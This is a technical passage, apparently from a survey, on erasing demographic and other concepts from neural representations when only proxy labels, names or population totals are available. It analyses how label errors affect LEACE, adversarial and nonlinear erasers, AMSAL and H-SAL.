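When errors follow a feature that the representation encodes, Cov(X,L) points partly toward that feature. To measure the damage, take the share of the variance in Z that the best linear regression on X explains (its R²). In whitened coordinates this is the squared length of Cov(X,Z) divided by the variance of Z. LEACE removes the component along the whitened Cov(X,L). If θ is the angle between the two whitened vectors, Pythagoras' theorem gives

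surviving share = 1 − cos²θ.

The cosine is also the correlation between two predictions, one from regressing Z on X and one from regressing L on X. Anyone with enough gold labels to fit the first regression reasonably well can estimate the cosine before erasing anything. With few gold labels, noise in that regression pulls the estimate toward zero and makes the expected leakage look worse than it is.

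Suppose the concept Z and another feature F are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time. The representation has two coordinates, X₁ = Z + noise and X₂ = F + noise, where the noise is independent with variance 1. The proxy label L equals F, so, like the voting lists in Lebanon, it accurately records something other than the target concept.

Here r = 0.8, and the identity becomes

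(0.8, 1) = 0.8·(1, 0.8) + (0, 0.36).

The extra 0.36 lies entirely on F's coordinate and tilts the erased direction toward it. If ρ is the correlation between Z and F (here also 0.8), the explained variance before erasure is 2/(4−ρ²) = 0.595, and cos θ = ρ(3−ρ²)/2 = 0.944, so 11% of the explained variance remains after erasure. The table compares this result with the result for a proxy that equals Z except for random flips at the same rate.

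| Agreement between L and Z | Explained variance before erasure (Z or F) | Z after, if L = F | Z after, if errors are random | F after, if L = F | F after, if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.595 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 75% | 0.533 | 0.281 | 0 | 0 | 0.281 |

At 75% agreement, erasure leaves 53% of the linearly explained variance in Z when L = F and none when the errors are random, even though the flip rates are the same.

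With L = F, linear readers can no longer recover any of F at either level of agreement. At 90% agreement, most of that loss would have happened even with perfect labels, since the features are so strongly correlated that an eraser fitted on Z itself lowers the explained variance of F from 0.595 to 0.065. Measuring the damage due to the proxy therefore requires comparing its eraser with one fitted on gold labels, rather than with the unedited representation.

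The leakage is also much larger for the cases that the proxy mislabels. At 90% agreement with L = F, both edited coordinates are multiples of X₁ − 0.8·X₂. Z and F mostly cancel in this expression when the proxy is right, leaving a signal of ±0.2, but they add when it is wrong, leaving ±1.8. If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear probe for Z is now right for 56% of the correctly labelled cases and 92% of the mislabelled ones, whereas the best one on the unedited vectors was right for 91% and 64%.

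The edit lowers overall accuracy from 89% to 60%, but it makes the people whom the proxy gets wrong, such as women who took the surname of a husband of another race, the easiest to classify. It adds no new information about them, since an attacker could have computed X₁ − 0.8·X₂ from the original vectors, but an ordinary probe will now find that information.

Erasers built on classifiers can go wrong in a similar way even when every label is correct. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a very favourable case, in which the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates separate its classes perfectly. They prove that a probe trained to separate the classes by the widest margin will still use the task's coordinates if these help with the few examples closest to the boundary. INLP's first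 projection then mixes task and concept, and later projections can't undo this. After enough rounds, INLP may destroy the whole representation.

In experiments on sentence pairs, sentiment, tweets and synthetic data, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between task and concept increased, until the task classifier did no better than chance. LEACE uses the average over all examples instead of the few near the boundary, and it stops after one step. But correlation also tilts the direction LEACE removes, as F's drop to 0.065 shows.

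### A guarantee for mislabelled concepts

In a post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Belrose proved which direction is safest to push a model's activations in when the quality of a proxy label is unknown. The theorem covers cases where someone wants to change a concept that a model uses, such as whether a statement is true, but the available labels reflect human misconceptions, or the model relies on a related concept instead.

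It assumes only that the model reads its concept Z with a linear score, β·x + α, whose weights β are unknown, and that this score predicts the proxy L better than a constant would. Let δ be the difference-in-means direction for L.

The proof starts by showing that β·δ must be positive. If it weren't, the average score among examples with L=1 would be no higher than among those with L=0. For a convex loss, replacing every score with the average for its class can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this never lowers the score where L=1 or raises it where L=0. The result would be a constant prediction that does at least as well as the score, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any weights with β·δ > 0 can beat a constant after suitable rescaling.

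Adding a unit vector u to the activations changes the score by β·u. The component of β along δ must be positive, but the component perpendicular to δ can be anything. If u has any perpendicular component, some permissible β has a large perpendicular component pointing the opposite way, and the edit would move the score in the wrong direction by an arbitrarily large amount. Only u = δ/|δ| always moves the score the right way, so it is the best choice in the worst case.

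This is a good argument for difference-in-means edits when the labels are doubtful, and it helps explain why they work well for steering. But it guarantees only the sign of the change. The size of β·δ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the edit may have very little effect.

The theorem doesn't guarantee full erasure either. Removing everything along δ leaves the part of β perpendicular to it, which a probe can still use. For a least-squares score, the theorem's assumption amounts to cos θ > 0, but complete erasure of Z requires cos θ = ±1. In the example with 75% agreement, cos θ is 0.69, so subtracting δ would reliably lower the score for Z, but erasing with the same labels leaves more than half of the explained variance.

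### Erasing with a label for every input

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting. If a label is available for every input that someone wants to edit, a smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI calls this version oracle LEACE. For a yes-or-no label it is simply

x′ = x − (L − P(L=1))·δ.

With balanced classes, oracle LEACE moves every example with L=1 by half of δ toward the other class, and every example with L=0 by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the class averages become equal. Ordinary LEACE predicts the label from x, while oracle LEACE uses the label itself. As a result, the mean squared change under oracle LEACE equals the change under ordinary LEACE multiplied by the explained variance of L. With an explained variance of 0.595, it would be about 60% as large.

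Oracle LEACE can make the label easier to predict from x′, because the edit depends directly on the label. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values and the classes differ by 0.3 on average. Oracle LEACE moves one class up by 0.15 and the other down by 0.15, so the decimal part now identifies each vector's label. In preliminary experiments, Belrose found that neural networks trained on vectors edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept, because it applies the same function to every vector regardless of its label.

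He and colleagues observed the same problem in their X-rays with an older method that, like oracle LEACE, subtracts whatever a regression on the attribute predicts. They used a small neural network, which also received the diagnosis as input, to detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUC rose from 0.88 on the unedited representations to 0.94 on the edited ones, and from 0.80 to 0.95 with a different image model.

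Oracle LEACE also moves mislabelled examples the wrong way. With balanced classes and 20% of labels flipped at random, the measured difference between the labelled classes is only 0.6 times the true difference. Oracle LEACE moves the correctly labelled 80% of each class toward the other class by 0.3 times the true difference. It moves the mislabelled 20% away by the same amount, which makes them stand out more than before. On average, each class moves toward the other by only 0.18 times the true difference, so 64% of that difference remains.

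If label errors are random, Oracle LEACE leaves a share of the original difference equal to 1 − corr(L,Z)². With 10% of labels flipped, that share is 36%. At the flip rates for the North Carolina voters, it would be 63% even if the errors were random. More data doesn't help, because the damage comes from the labels of the inputs being edited, not from a poor estimate of δ. Given enough data, ordinary LEACE would remove the whole difference, since its edit doesn't use individual labels. Oracle LEACE is therefore a poor choice with proxy labels unless they are nearly perfect and only linear probes will be applied to the result.

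## Adversarial training and nonlinear erasure with a proxy label

A nonlinear eraser tries to make the representation statistically independent of the label, so that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict the label. This is a stronger goal than linear guardedness, but it depends on the label in much the same way. Independence from the proxy implies independence from the target if the label errors are random, but if the errors follow some other feature, even a perfect eraser can leave the target predictable from the representation.

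### The adversarial game

Adversarial training involves three networks. The encoder turns an input into a representation, the task head predicts the task label W from that representation, and the adversary predicts the concept label L from it. In the tweet experiments of Elazar and Goldberg, the encoder was a small recurrent network, and the task head and the adversary had one hidden layer each. A training step goes as follows:

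1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of texts.
2. The task head and the adversary make their predictions, and each changes its own weights to reduce its own loss.
3. Both losses also send gradients back to the encoder. The task head's gradient arrives unchanged, but a gradient-reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ.
4. The encoder follows the sum of the two, so it changes in a way that helps the task head and hurts the adversary.

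The number λ sets how much the encoder sacrifices the task to defeat the adversary.

*Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) adapts a standard proof to show what the adversarial part of this game would achieve at its optimum. Let p₁ and p₀ be the distributions of the representation for L=1 and L=0, with the two classes weighted equally. For a fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs p₁/(p₁+p₀), and its score is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p₁ and p₀, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The encoder is trained to minimize this score, so at the optimum p₁ and p₀ are equal and no probe can predict L better than chance.

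The proof assumes the adversary is always optimal for the current encoder and the encoder reaches the optimum. It also leaves out the task head. If W and L are correlated, a representation that is good for the task will usually contain some information about L, and the trained encoder will be a compromise between task performance and removing that information.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

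Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that training can end far from that optimum in practice. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, with an adversary trained to predict race, gender or age. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance in their balanced data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. In one run where the adversary was trained on race labels, its accuracy was 49.0%, while the new classifier's was 56.0%.

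| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For gender, adversarial training removed only about a sixth of the accuracy above chance. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier for race did even better, reaching 59.7% accuracy.

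Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, values of λ up to 5, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered leakage from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task at all. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the data so that 80% of one sentiment class had one race label and 80% of the other class had the other label, leakage was 60.6% with a single adversary and higher with larger adversaries.

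Fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the adversary's own training data, with 58% to 64% accuracy, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training. An adversary at chance has failed only against the encoder's current state, and another classifier might still succeed. Rare words also seem to contribute. The tweets that at least nine out of ten fresh classifiers got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers split evenly, and the encoder had few chances to learn to hide such words.

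Some of those tweets contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Because the race labels mark dialect, these experiments do not show how much anyone could still learn about the writers' race.

### When independence from the proxy is enough

Suppose that an eraser does reach full independence from L. Write X′ for its output, and assume that the label errors are random, so that L is independent of X once Z is fixed. X′ is computed from X alone, so L is also independent of X′ once Z is fixed. Then

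P(L=1|X′) = (1−b)·P(Z=1|X′) + a·P(Z=0|X′) = a + r·P(Z=1|X′).

If X′ is independent of L, the left side is the same for every value of X′. If r isn't 0, P(Z=1|X′) must then be constant too, so X′ is independent of Z and no probe, linear or not, can recover Z from it. With more than two classes, the same argument works if the rows of the table T are linearly independent.

The proof doesn't cover erasers that also take the label as input, such as oracle LEACE. It also applies to the whole population, not the training set, because a large encoder could memorise which training examples have wrong labels.

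Near-independence is less reassuring, because the equation shrinks every difference in the target to r times its size. Suppose the classes are balanced and 40% of the labels are flipped at random, so r = 0.2. If the best possible probe for the proxy is 52% accurate, the best possible probe for the target is 60% accurate. Stopping training when the proxy looks almost unpredictable could therefore leave substantial information about the target in the representation.

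Dai and Wang prove almost the same result for a method called FairGNN. It is meant for social networks in which only a few people have disclosed a sensitive attribute. One network estimates the attribute for everyone else, and an adversary then uses those estimates as labels while a second network learns to classify people. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- The estimated attribute is independent of the representation once the true attribute is fixed.
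- People with different estimates have different probabilities of having the attribute.

If the random-error condition holds and r ≠ 0, then by the theorem the classifier's predictions at the optimum have the same distribution in both true groups.

Dai and Wang argue that the independence assumption generally holds because the two networks share no parameters. This argument is weak because both networks use the same data. In one of their datasets, from the Slovak social network Pokec, the sensitive attribute is the user's region, and 95% of friendships link people in the same region. If a user's friends mostly live in the other region, the estimate of that user's region is likely to be wrong. The classifier also builds its representation of the user partly from those friends, so the representation will tend to reflect the same mistake.

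The method nevertheless worked well in practice. The task was to predict a user's field of work in a dataset of 67,797 users, and training used the true region of only 200 of them. With the better of two classifiers, the gap between regions in the rate of positive predictions fell from 9.1 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 70.4% to 70.1%. Using a much weaker estimator, with an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.80, made the gap only slightly larger.

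These results are better evidence than most because they were tested against true regions. However, FairGNN also penalises the covariance between predictions and estimated regions, and the gap was much larger without that penalty. A small gap in average predictions also doesn't show that the representation is independent of region. Showing that would require a fresh probe.

### A perfect eraser that misses the target

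The proof fails at its first step when the label's errors depend on the features. As an invented example, suppose a statement is deceptive (Z = 1) when it is false (F = 1) and the speaker knows the truth (G = 1). Let F and G be independent, each equal to 1 half the time, and let the representation record both. The proxy label marks every false statement, so L = F. It therefore marks every deceptive statement (b = 0), but it also marks honest mistakes, which make up a third of the non-deceptive statements (a = 1/3). This gives r = 2/3, a better value than that of the race labels for the North Carolina voters.

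An eraser can make this representation fully independent of L by deleting F and keeping G. But a probe that answers "deceptive" whenever the speaker knows the truth will catch every deception and wrongly flag a third of the honest statements, which are exactly the error rates of the original label. The target is therefore as easy to predict after perfect erasure as it is from the proxy itself. A stronger eraser wouldn't help, because G is independent of L and the labels can't be used to identify it for removal.

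There is a general limit on how bad this can get. Measured in bits, the information that X′ carries about Z is at most the information it carries about Z and L together. If X′ is independent of L, all of that must be information about Z that L doesn't already provide. So

I(X′;Z) ≤ H(Z|L),

where I is the information shared by two variables and H(Z|L) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once L is known. For the North Carolina voters, being Black or not has an uncertainty of 0.785 bits, and 0.553 bits remain after seeing the proxy. Perfect erasure of that proxy could therefore leave up to 70% of the uncertainty about race open to a probe. This is a ceiling and not a prediction, since with random errors the true figure would be zero.

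### Probes that use the wrong features

An adversary can also fail when every label is correct, because it learns the concept from examples and may learn something else instead. Kumar and colleagues proved this for both adversarial training and INLP.

Their adversarial theorem is easiest to see with two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. Suppose the encoder compresses both into a single number, using either the profession direction alone or a slanted direction that mixes in some gender. In their example, both directions give the adversary 50% accuracy on gender and the task head 100% accuracy on profession. But the slanted direction separates the professions by a wider margin, so training selects it. The final classifier therefore uses gender even though the adversary predicts gender no better than chance.

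The theorem assumes frozen representations with separate coordinates for task and concept, linear networks, and a loss that rewards wide margins. If the examples closest to the decision boundary also meet a further condition, even the full objective, with the adversary's part included, favours the encoder that mixes gender into its output.

The experiments dropped these assumptions. They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions.

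Kumar and colleagues measured a classifier's reliance on the concept by comparing its accuracy on minority cases, which break the correlation (such as contradictions without negation), with that of a "clean" classifier. The clean classifier was trained on examples that all had the same concept value. If it gets 80% of the minority cases right and another classifier gets 60%, the other classifier has a spuriousness score of |1 − 60/80| = 0.25.

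Adversarial training lowered this score on the contradiction task, but the score stayed well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, which covered gender and race, adversarial training did not lower it significantly. On the synthetic data, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training.

The most worrying experiments started from a clean classifier, which did not use the concept, so ideal erasure would have changed nothing. Adversarial training made the classifier start using the concept at every level of correlation. INLP had a similar effect on the synthetic data. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. If INLP was stopped at that point, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. INLP lowers even a clean classifier's task accuracy,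 which also makes amnesic probing unreliable.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's test, because a concept may be present in a representation without the task classifier using it. This criticism holds if the aim is a fair classifier, but not if the aim is to share representations without revealing private information, since an attacker can read the concept from the representation whether or not the classifier uses it.

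Later methods address part of this critique. LEACE doesn't train a probe, and some nonlinear erasers replace the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence, so they don't rely on the features that one classifier uses. But these methods can't remove the correlation between the task and the concept. If task and concept labels agree 80% of the time, the task features alone predict the concept with 80% accuracy, and making the representation fully independent of the concept requires damaging those features.

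### How current nonlinear erasers work

Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Covariance detects only linear relationships, but two variables are independent exactly when every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a very large family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the variables are independent. It also has a simple formula, so a network can be trained to minimise it.

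In each round of Obliviator, an encoder first learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and both the original representation and the round's input, as well as the task labels if they are available. The method then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that correlate strongly with those variables but not at all with the concept. The values of these functions become the next round's input. Working gradually gives the encoder more chances to keep useful information than a single large change would.

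With BERT vectors adapted to each task, the best earlier method left a nonlinear probe 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on the biographies and two tweet tasks. Obliviator brought the probe close to chance on all three.

The covariance identity for linear erasers applies to every function that HSIC uses. For random errors and a yes-or-no concept, this gives HSIC(X′,L) = r²·HSIC(X′,Z). The same erasers minimize both, but HSIC(X′,L) is only 0.36 times as large as HSIC(X′,Z) when 20% of labels in each class are flipped, and 0.04 times as large when 40% are. An eraser that balances HSIC against preserving information will therefore erase too little unless the weight on HSIC is raised.

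MANCE, by Avitan and colleagues, keeps the trained probe but confines its edits to the region that ordinary inputs occupy. For each vector, it finds the nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary. It then computes the direction that would most change a nonlinear probe's prediction, and keeps only the part along those local directions. It limits each step to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours. MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds, because each edit can expose information that the previous probe did not use.

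The best version first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. They allowed a loss of at most 5 points of accuracy on a control concept. The method stayed within that limit for 38 of the 39 model-concept pairs, and in those a fresh probe's accuracy was about 0.1 points from chance on average. The gap was 4.0 points with Obliviator and 18.6 with LEACE. For gender, the method reduced the probe to chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none. Without the restriction to local directions, the gap was 10.0 points, so the restriction accounts for much of the improvement.

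Simai and colleagues train an encoder that compresses each vector into 512 numbers, with a penalty on the HSIC between those numbers and the concept label. The decoder gets the concept from the label when it rebuilds the vector, so including the concept in the encoding doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the encoder can use its whole capacity for everything else. No part of the model is trained against another, so training is more stable than adversarial training. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, a full run took about 9 minutes, compared with 25 for Obliviator without occupation labels.

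The table compares the two methods on the biographies at similar levels of leakage. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time. Obliviator's range covers versions with and without occupation labels, which the encoder–decoder method didn't use.

| Language model | Accuracy of a gender probe after erasure | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
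| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

These figures are probably a little flattering to both methods, because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each.

In all three papers, the leakage scores use the same kind of labels as the erasure, so these scores measure only how well the eraser removed whatever those labels mark.

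### Stronger erasers and wrong labels

Akbari and colleagues came closest to testing imperfect data when they used Obliviator to erase the race label from representations of tweets in deliberately skewed samples. In one sample, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The same amount of erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when the sample was more skewed. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence between representation and label.

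In the 80% sample, a tweet's sentiment predicts its race label with 80% accuracy, so an eraser can't reduce a probe's accuracy on race to chance without also removing sentiment. A proxy whose errors correlated with sentiment would create the same kind of link and should cause similar damage. But the skewing didn't change how accurate the labels were, so the test can't show how much of the target concept remains after erasure with wrong labels.

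A simulation by Simai and colleagues isolates the damage more cleanly. They generated vectors from three independent hidden quantities and a concept label, and made the label depend increasingly on one of the three. After erasure, a nonlinear probe for the label stayed at chance at every level of dependence. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable. The one tied to the label mostly survived at weak and moderate dependence but gradually disappeared as the dependence grew. Simai and colleagues present this as the desired behaviour, and it is when the labels are correct. But if the label were a proxy and that quantity were the feature behind its mistakes, the same results would describe proxy-specific erasure, and the leakage score would still look perfect.

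LEACE would do less damage here, because it removes only linearly decodable information about the label. An eraser that achieves full independence also removes whatever a nonlinear classifier could still read about the feature after LEACE. MANCE restricts edits to the region of natural inputs, but this is unlikely to prevent the additional loss, because dialect, sentiment and text length all vary naturally between inputs and so lie along the directions that MANCE allows.

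Better preservation can also keep information about the concept that should be erased. In the deception example, F and G are independent and together determine the representation, as Simai and colleagues' theorem requires. With falsehood as the label, the theorem guarantees that a perfect encoder removes F and keeps all the information in G, which a probe can then use to detect deception. A less precise eraser might have destroyed some of that information by accident.

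Random errors cause a different problem for the encoder–decoder method. Correct labels always give the decoder the concept. If 20% of the labels in two balanced classes are wrong, the label accounts for only 36% of the variance in the target, and the decoder needs the other 64% to reconstruct the vectors accurately. For example, if a woman is labelled "man", the decoder can't reconstruct her vector well unless the encoder's output indicates that she is a woman. The reconstruction loss therefore rewards the encoder for leaking the target, while the HSIC penalty for leaking it is weaker than it would be with correct labels. Full independence from the proxy would still remove the target, but the reconstruction loss now works against reaching it.

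## Erasing demographic attributes from names, profiles and unmatched records

The erasers described so far need a label, even a poor one, for every example used to fit them. Sometimes nobody has recorded people's race or gender, but their names or profile texts are available, or at least the demographic make-up of the whole population. This information can replace labels, but it also reflects many things besides the target attribute, and an eraser fitted on it can remove those things instead.

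### Penalising a classifier for using names

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used names to make an occupation classifier fairer. Names with similar social associations tend to have similar word embeddings, so the researchers averaged the embeddings of each person's first and last name into one vector. They then added a penalty to the classifier's training loss. One version penalises the covariance, within each occupation, between this name vector and the probability the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. The other sorts the name vectors into clusters and penalises differences between clusters in the average of that probability. The clustering uses no demographic labels, but among 12 clusters of names from the study's biographies, one contained mostly Asian names and another mostly white women's names.

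The classifier never receives names as input, so it does not need them after training. The penalty can also help people whose gender might be guessed wrongly from their names, such as a woman called Alex. But the penalty acts only on the classifier's predictions, so a probe could still detect gender in a network's internal representations.

On the ADULT income data, the covariance penalty reduced the gender gap in correct predictions from 29.9 to 16.3 percentage points and the race gap from 12.0 to 8.0. Accuracy, averaged over the two income classes, fell from 79.5% to 79.0%. The gains on the biographies were much smaller. The cluster penalty did best there, reducing the gender gap from 17.3 to 16.5 points and the race gap from 5.1 to 4.7.

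The ADULT result probably overstates how well real names work as proxies. The dataset contains no names, so Romanov and colleagues gave each person a first name drawn at random from a list matching their recorded race and gender. Once race and gender are fixed, such a name is independent of everything else about the person, and proxies do least harm when their errors are random in this way. Real names don't meet this condition. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) notes that they can also signal age, class and region, and that they can't reveal that someone is non-binary.

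The datasets differ in more than signal quality. ADULT includes race and sex among the classifier's inputs, so the penalty can work by shrinking their weights. The biography classifier had more than 11,000 word features and overfitted. In one run on biographies without names and pronouns, the gender gap was 5 points on the training texts and 11.2 on new ones. Romanov and colleagues guessed the race labels for the biographies from the names, so their race results partly test the penalty against the same signal it uses.

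### Directions from names that researchers assign

Researchers can get a cleaner signal by assigning the names themselves. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a synthetic set of short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in which names and other cues indicate race and gender. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each attribute at every layer of a language model, rescaled by the spread of each coordinate. Then, as the model read real résumés, they set every activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

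When the prompt included details such as a company's name and culture, models screening résumés favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points, despite instructions to avoid bias. The edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on anonymised résumés that signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. However, Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions and did not try to remove everything the models represent about race.

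Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with transfer. In a Gemma model, editing the race subspace they found in university admissions decisions reduced a hiring bias score by 63%. In LLaMA 3.2, editing the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings. They conclude that race representations are specific to the decision task. Their models had two to three billion parameters, while those Karvonen and Marks edited had 12 to 27 billion, which might explain part of the disagreement. Success with one model and task is weak evidence that a name-based direction will work for another.

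### Guessing who has the attribute

Sometimes there are no names either, only population totals. A company might know that half of its users are women without knowing which half. Shao and colleagues designed AMSAL (assignment-maximization spectral attribute removal) for this case. It guesses who has which attribute value by looking for the assignment that covaries most strongly with the representations:

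1. Assign the attribute values to the inputs at random.
2. Compute the covariance matrix between the representations and the assigned values. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds pairs of directions, one in each space, with the greatest covariance.
3. Project the inputs and the values onto those directions. Reassign the values so that the projections match as well as possible, while keeping the number of inputs with each value within 20–30% of its known share.
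4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 100 times. Do this from three random starts and keep the result with the greatest covariance.
5. Remove the directions found in this way from the representations.

The last step uses SAL, an eraser that Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL projects out the k directions of X that covary most with the label. Unlike LEACE, it doesn't whiten the vectors first, so it generally changes them more than linear guardedness requires.

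For a binary attribute such as gender, AMSAL in effect splits the representations into two groups of roughly the right sizes that lie as far apart as possible. It doesn't identify which group is the women, but swapping the two labels leaves the erased direction unchanged. The main risk is that the widest split is unrelated to gender.

The table compares AMSAL with SAL fitted on the true assignments. The gap is the typical difference between groups in how often the classifier is right, in percentage points.

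| Data and representation | Correct assignments | Gap before | Gap with AMSAL | Gap with true assignments | Task accuracy before, with AMSAL, with true assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 85% | 20 | 18 | 18 | 79%, 79%, 79% |
| Biographies, fastText word embeddings | about 55% | 20 | 17 | 12 | 77%, 74%, 76% |
| Tweets, race label | 55–59% | 14 | 17 | 11 | 77%, 52%, 76% |

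BERT's vectors for the biographies separate so clearly by gender that k-means, a standard clustering method, assigned every one correctly. AMSAL did as well here as SAL did with the true assignments, but that standard is easy to meet because SAL barely reduced the gap even with correct labels. INLP, which gives a better comparison, lowered the gap to 9 points when fitted on AMSAL's assignments and to 8 when fitted on the true ones, though both versions reduced accuracy by more than 10 points. With fastText, the assignments were little better than guesses, and AMSAL achieved an improvement of only 3 points, compared with 8 for the true assignments.

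AMSAL can also handle several attributes at once. Shao and colleagues tried it on about 3,000 tweets by 817 users who had stated their age and gender in a survey, treating each combination of three age groups and two genders as one value. Erasure with AMSAL's guessed assignments made a sentiment predictor's errors slightly more even across ages and genders than erasure with the true assignments. With so few users, the difference is too small to show that guessing was better.

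### When the assignment finds the task

The tweets in the table show how AMSAL can fail. Half of the tweets had each race label, and half had each sentiment. Shao and colleagues found that AMSAL's assignments matched race 55–59% of the time but sentiment 74–76% of the time, so the algorithm had found sentiment, the task label W, instead of race, the target. Removing the directions it found reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy almost to chance and widened the race gap.

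Shao and colleagues justify AMSAL with a proof that the correct assignment very probably has greater total covariance with the representations than a randomly shuffled one. The proof doesn't rule out other assignments with greater covariance than the correct one, such as one that follows sentiment.

AMSAL should be less likely to confuse race with sentiment when the two have different proportions. If 80% of tweets are positive and the algorithm divides them into two groups of similar size, its assignment can't follow sentiment exactly. Shao and colleagues ran this test and report that AMSAL could now distinguish race from sentiment. The gap fell from 6 points to 4, but the different proportions didn't prevent most of the damage to the sentiment classifier. Its macro F1 score, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.66 to 0.49, compared with 0.65 using the true assignments and 0.44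 for always giving the same answer.

A small set of gold labels can help AMSAL choose among candidate assignments. Shao and colleagues used gold labels for 20% of the examples and kept the assignment that best matched those labels. For biographies encoded with BERT, this raised the share of correct assignments from 85% to 99%. They also used CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that measures how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one, with 50% as the ideal. BERT's gender score fell from 57.3% to 54.2% without gold labels and to 51.5% with them, the same as with the true assignments. For race and religion, even the true assignments made BERT's score worse, so more accurate assignments would not have helped.

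Even with gold labels, task accuracy on the balanced tweets was still only 57%, and the race gap rose to 29 points. The algorithm uses the labels only to choose among assignments it has already found, and all of those followed sentiment. Fitting the eraser directly on the roughly 6,000 labelled tweets would have been better. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, SAL needed only 5,000 labelled tweets from the same corpus to lower the race gap from 14 to 11 points with no loss of accuracy. When a few thousand gold labels are available, this approach is worth trying before guessing the rest.

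When there are no gold labels, Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the final assignment with the task label. Strong agreement suggests that erasure will hurt task performance. Weak agreement is less informative, because the assignment may follow a third feature, such as the topic of a text, that has no labels to compare against.

### Replacing the label with a self-description

Many websites let users describe themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used these texts in a variant of SAL called H-SAL. Let X be the representation of an answer on a question-and-answer site, and let H be a language model's representation of the "About Me" text of the person who wrote it. H-SAL computes the covariance matrix between X and H, finds the k directions of X with the largest singular values, and projects them out:

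X′ = (I − UUᵀ)X,

where the columns of U are those k directions. A self-description may mention someone's country, education and job, so a single edit can target several attributes. H also has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so k can be much larger than with a label for two or five groups.

H-SAL removes information about the target Z from X only to the extent that H also contains that information. Suppose answers reveal both the writer's gender and hobbies, which are unrelated, but the self-descriptions mention only hobbies. H-SAL would then remove the information about hobbies and leave the information about gender.

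Even if H mentions the target, much of the link between a profile and an answer may come from something else. In an example from Shao, Zhao and colleagues, both the user's profile and the user's answer mention the programming language C#. The covariance identity for proxy labels also applies to vectors, and shared interests like this one fall into its second term, E[Cov(X,H|Z)], which produces proxy-specific erasure. If subject expertise is the strongest link, H-SAL removes it first.

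Shao, Zhao and colleagues formalise the condition with a bound. First whiten X, H and Z. Let ρ₁ be the largest correlation between any direction of X and any direction of Z, ρ₂ the largest between X and H, and ρ₃ the largest between H and Z. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the direction of H that best matches X and the direction of H that best matches Z. Then

ρ₁ ≥ f(ρ₂, f(ρ₃, c)), where f(p, q) = max{0, pq − √((1−p²)(1−q²))}.

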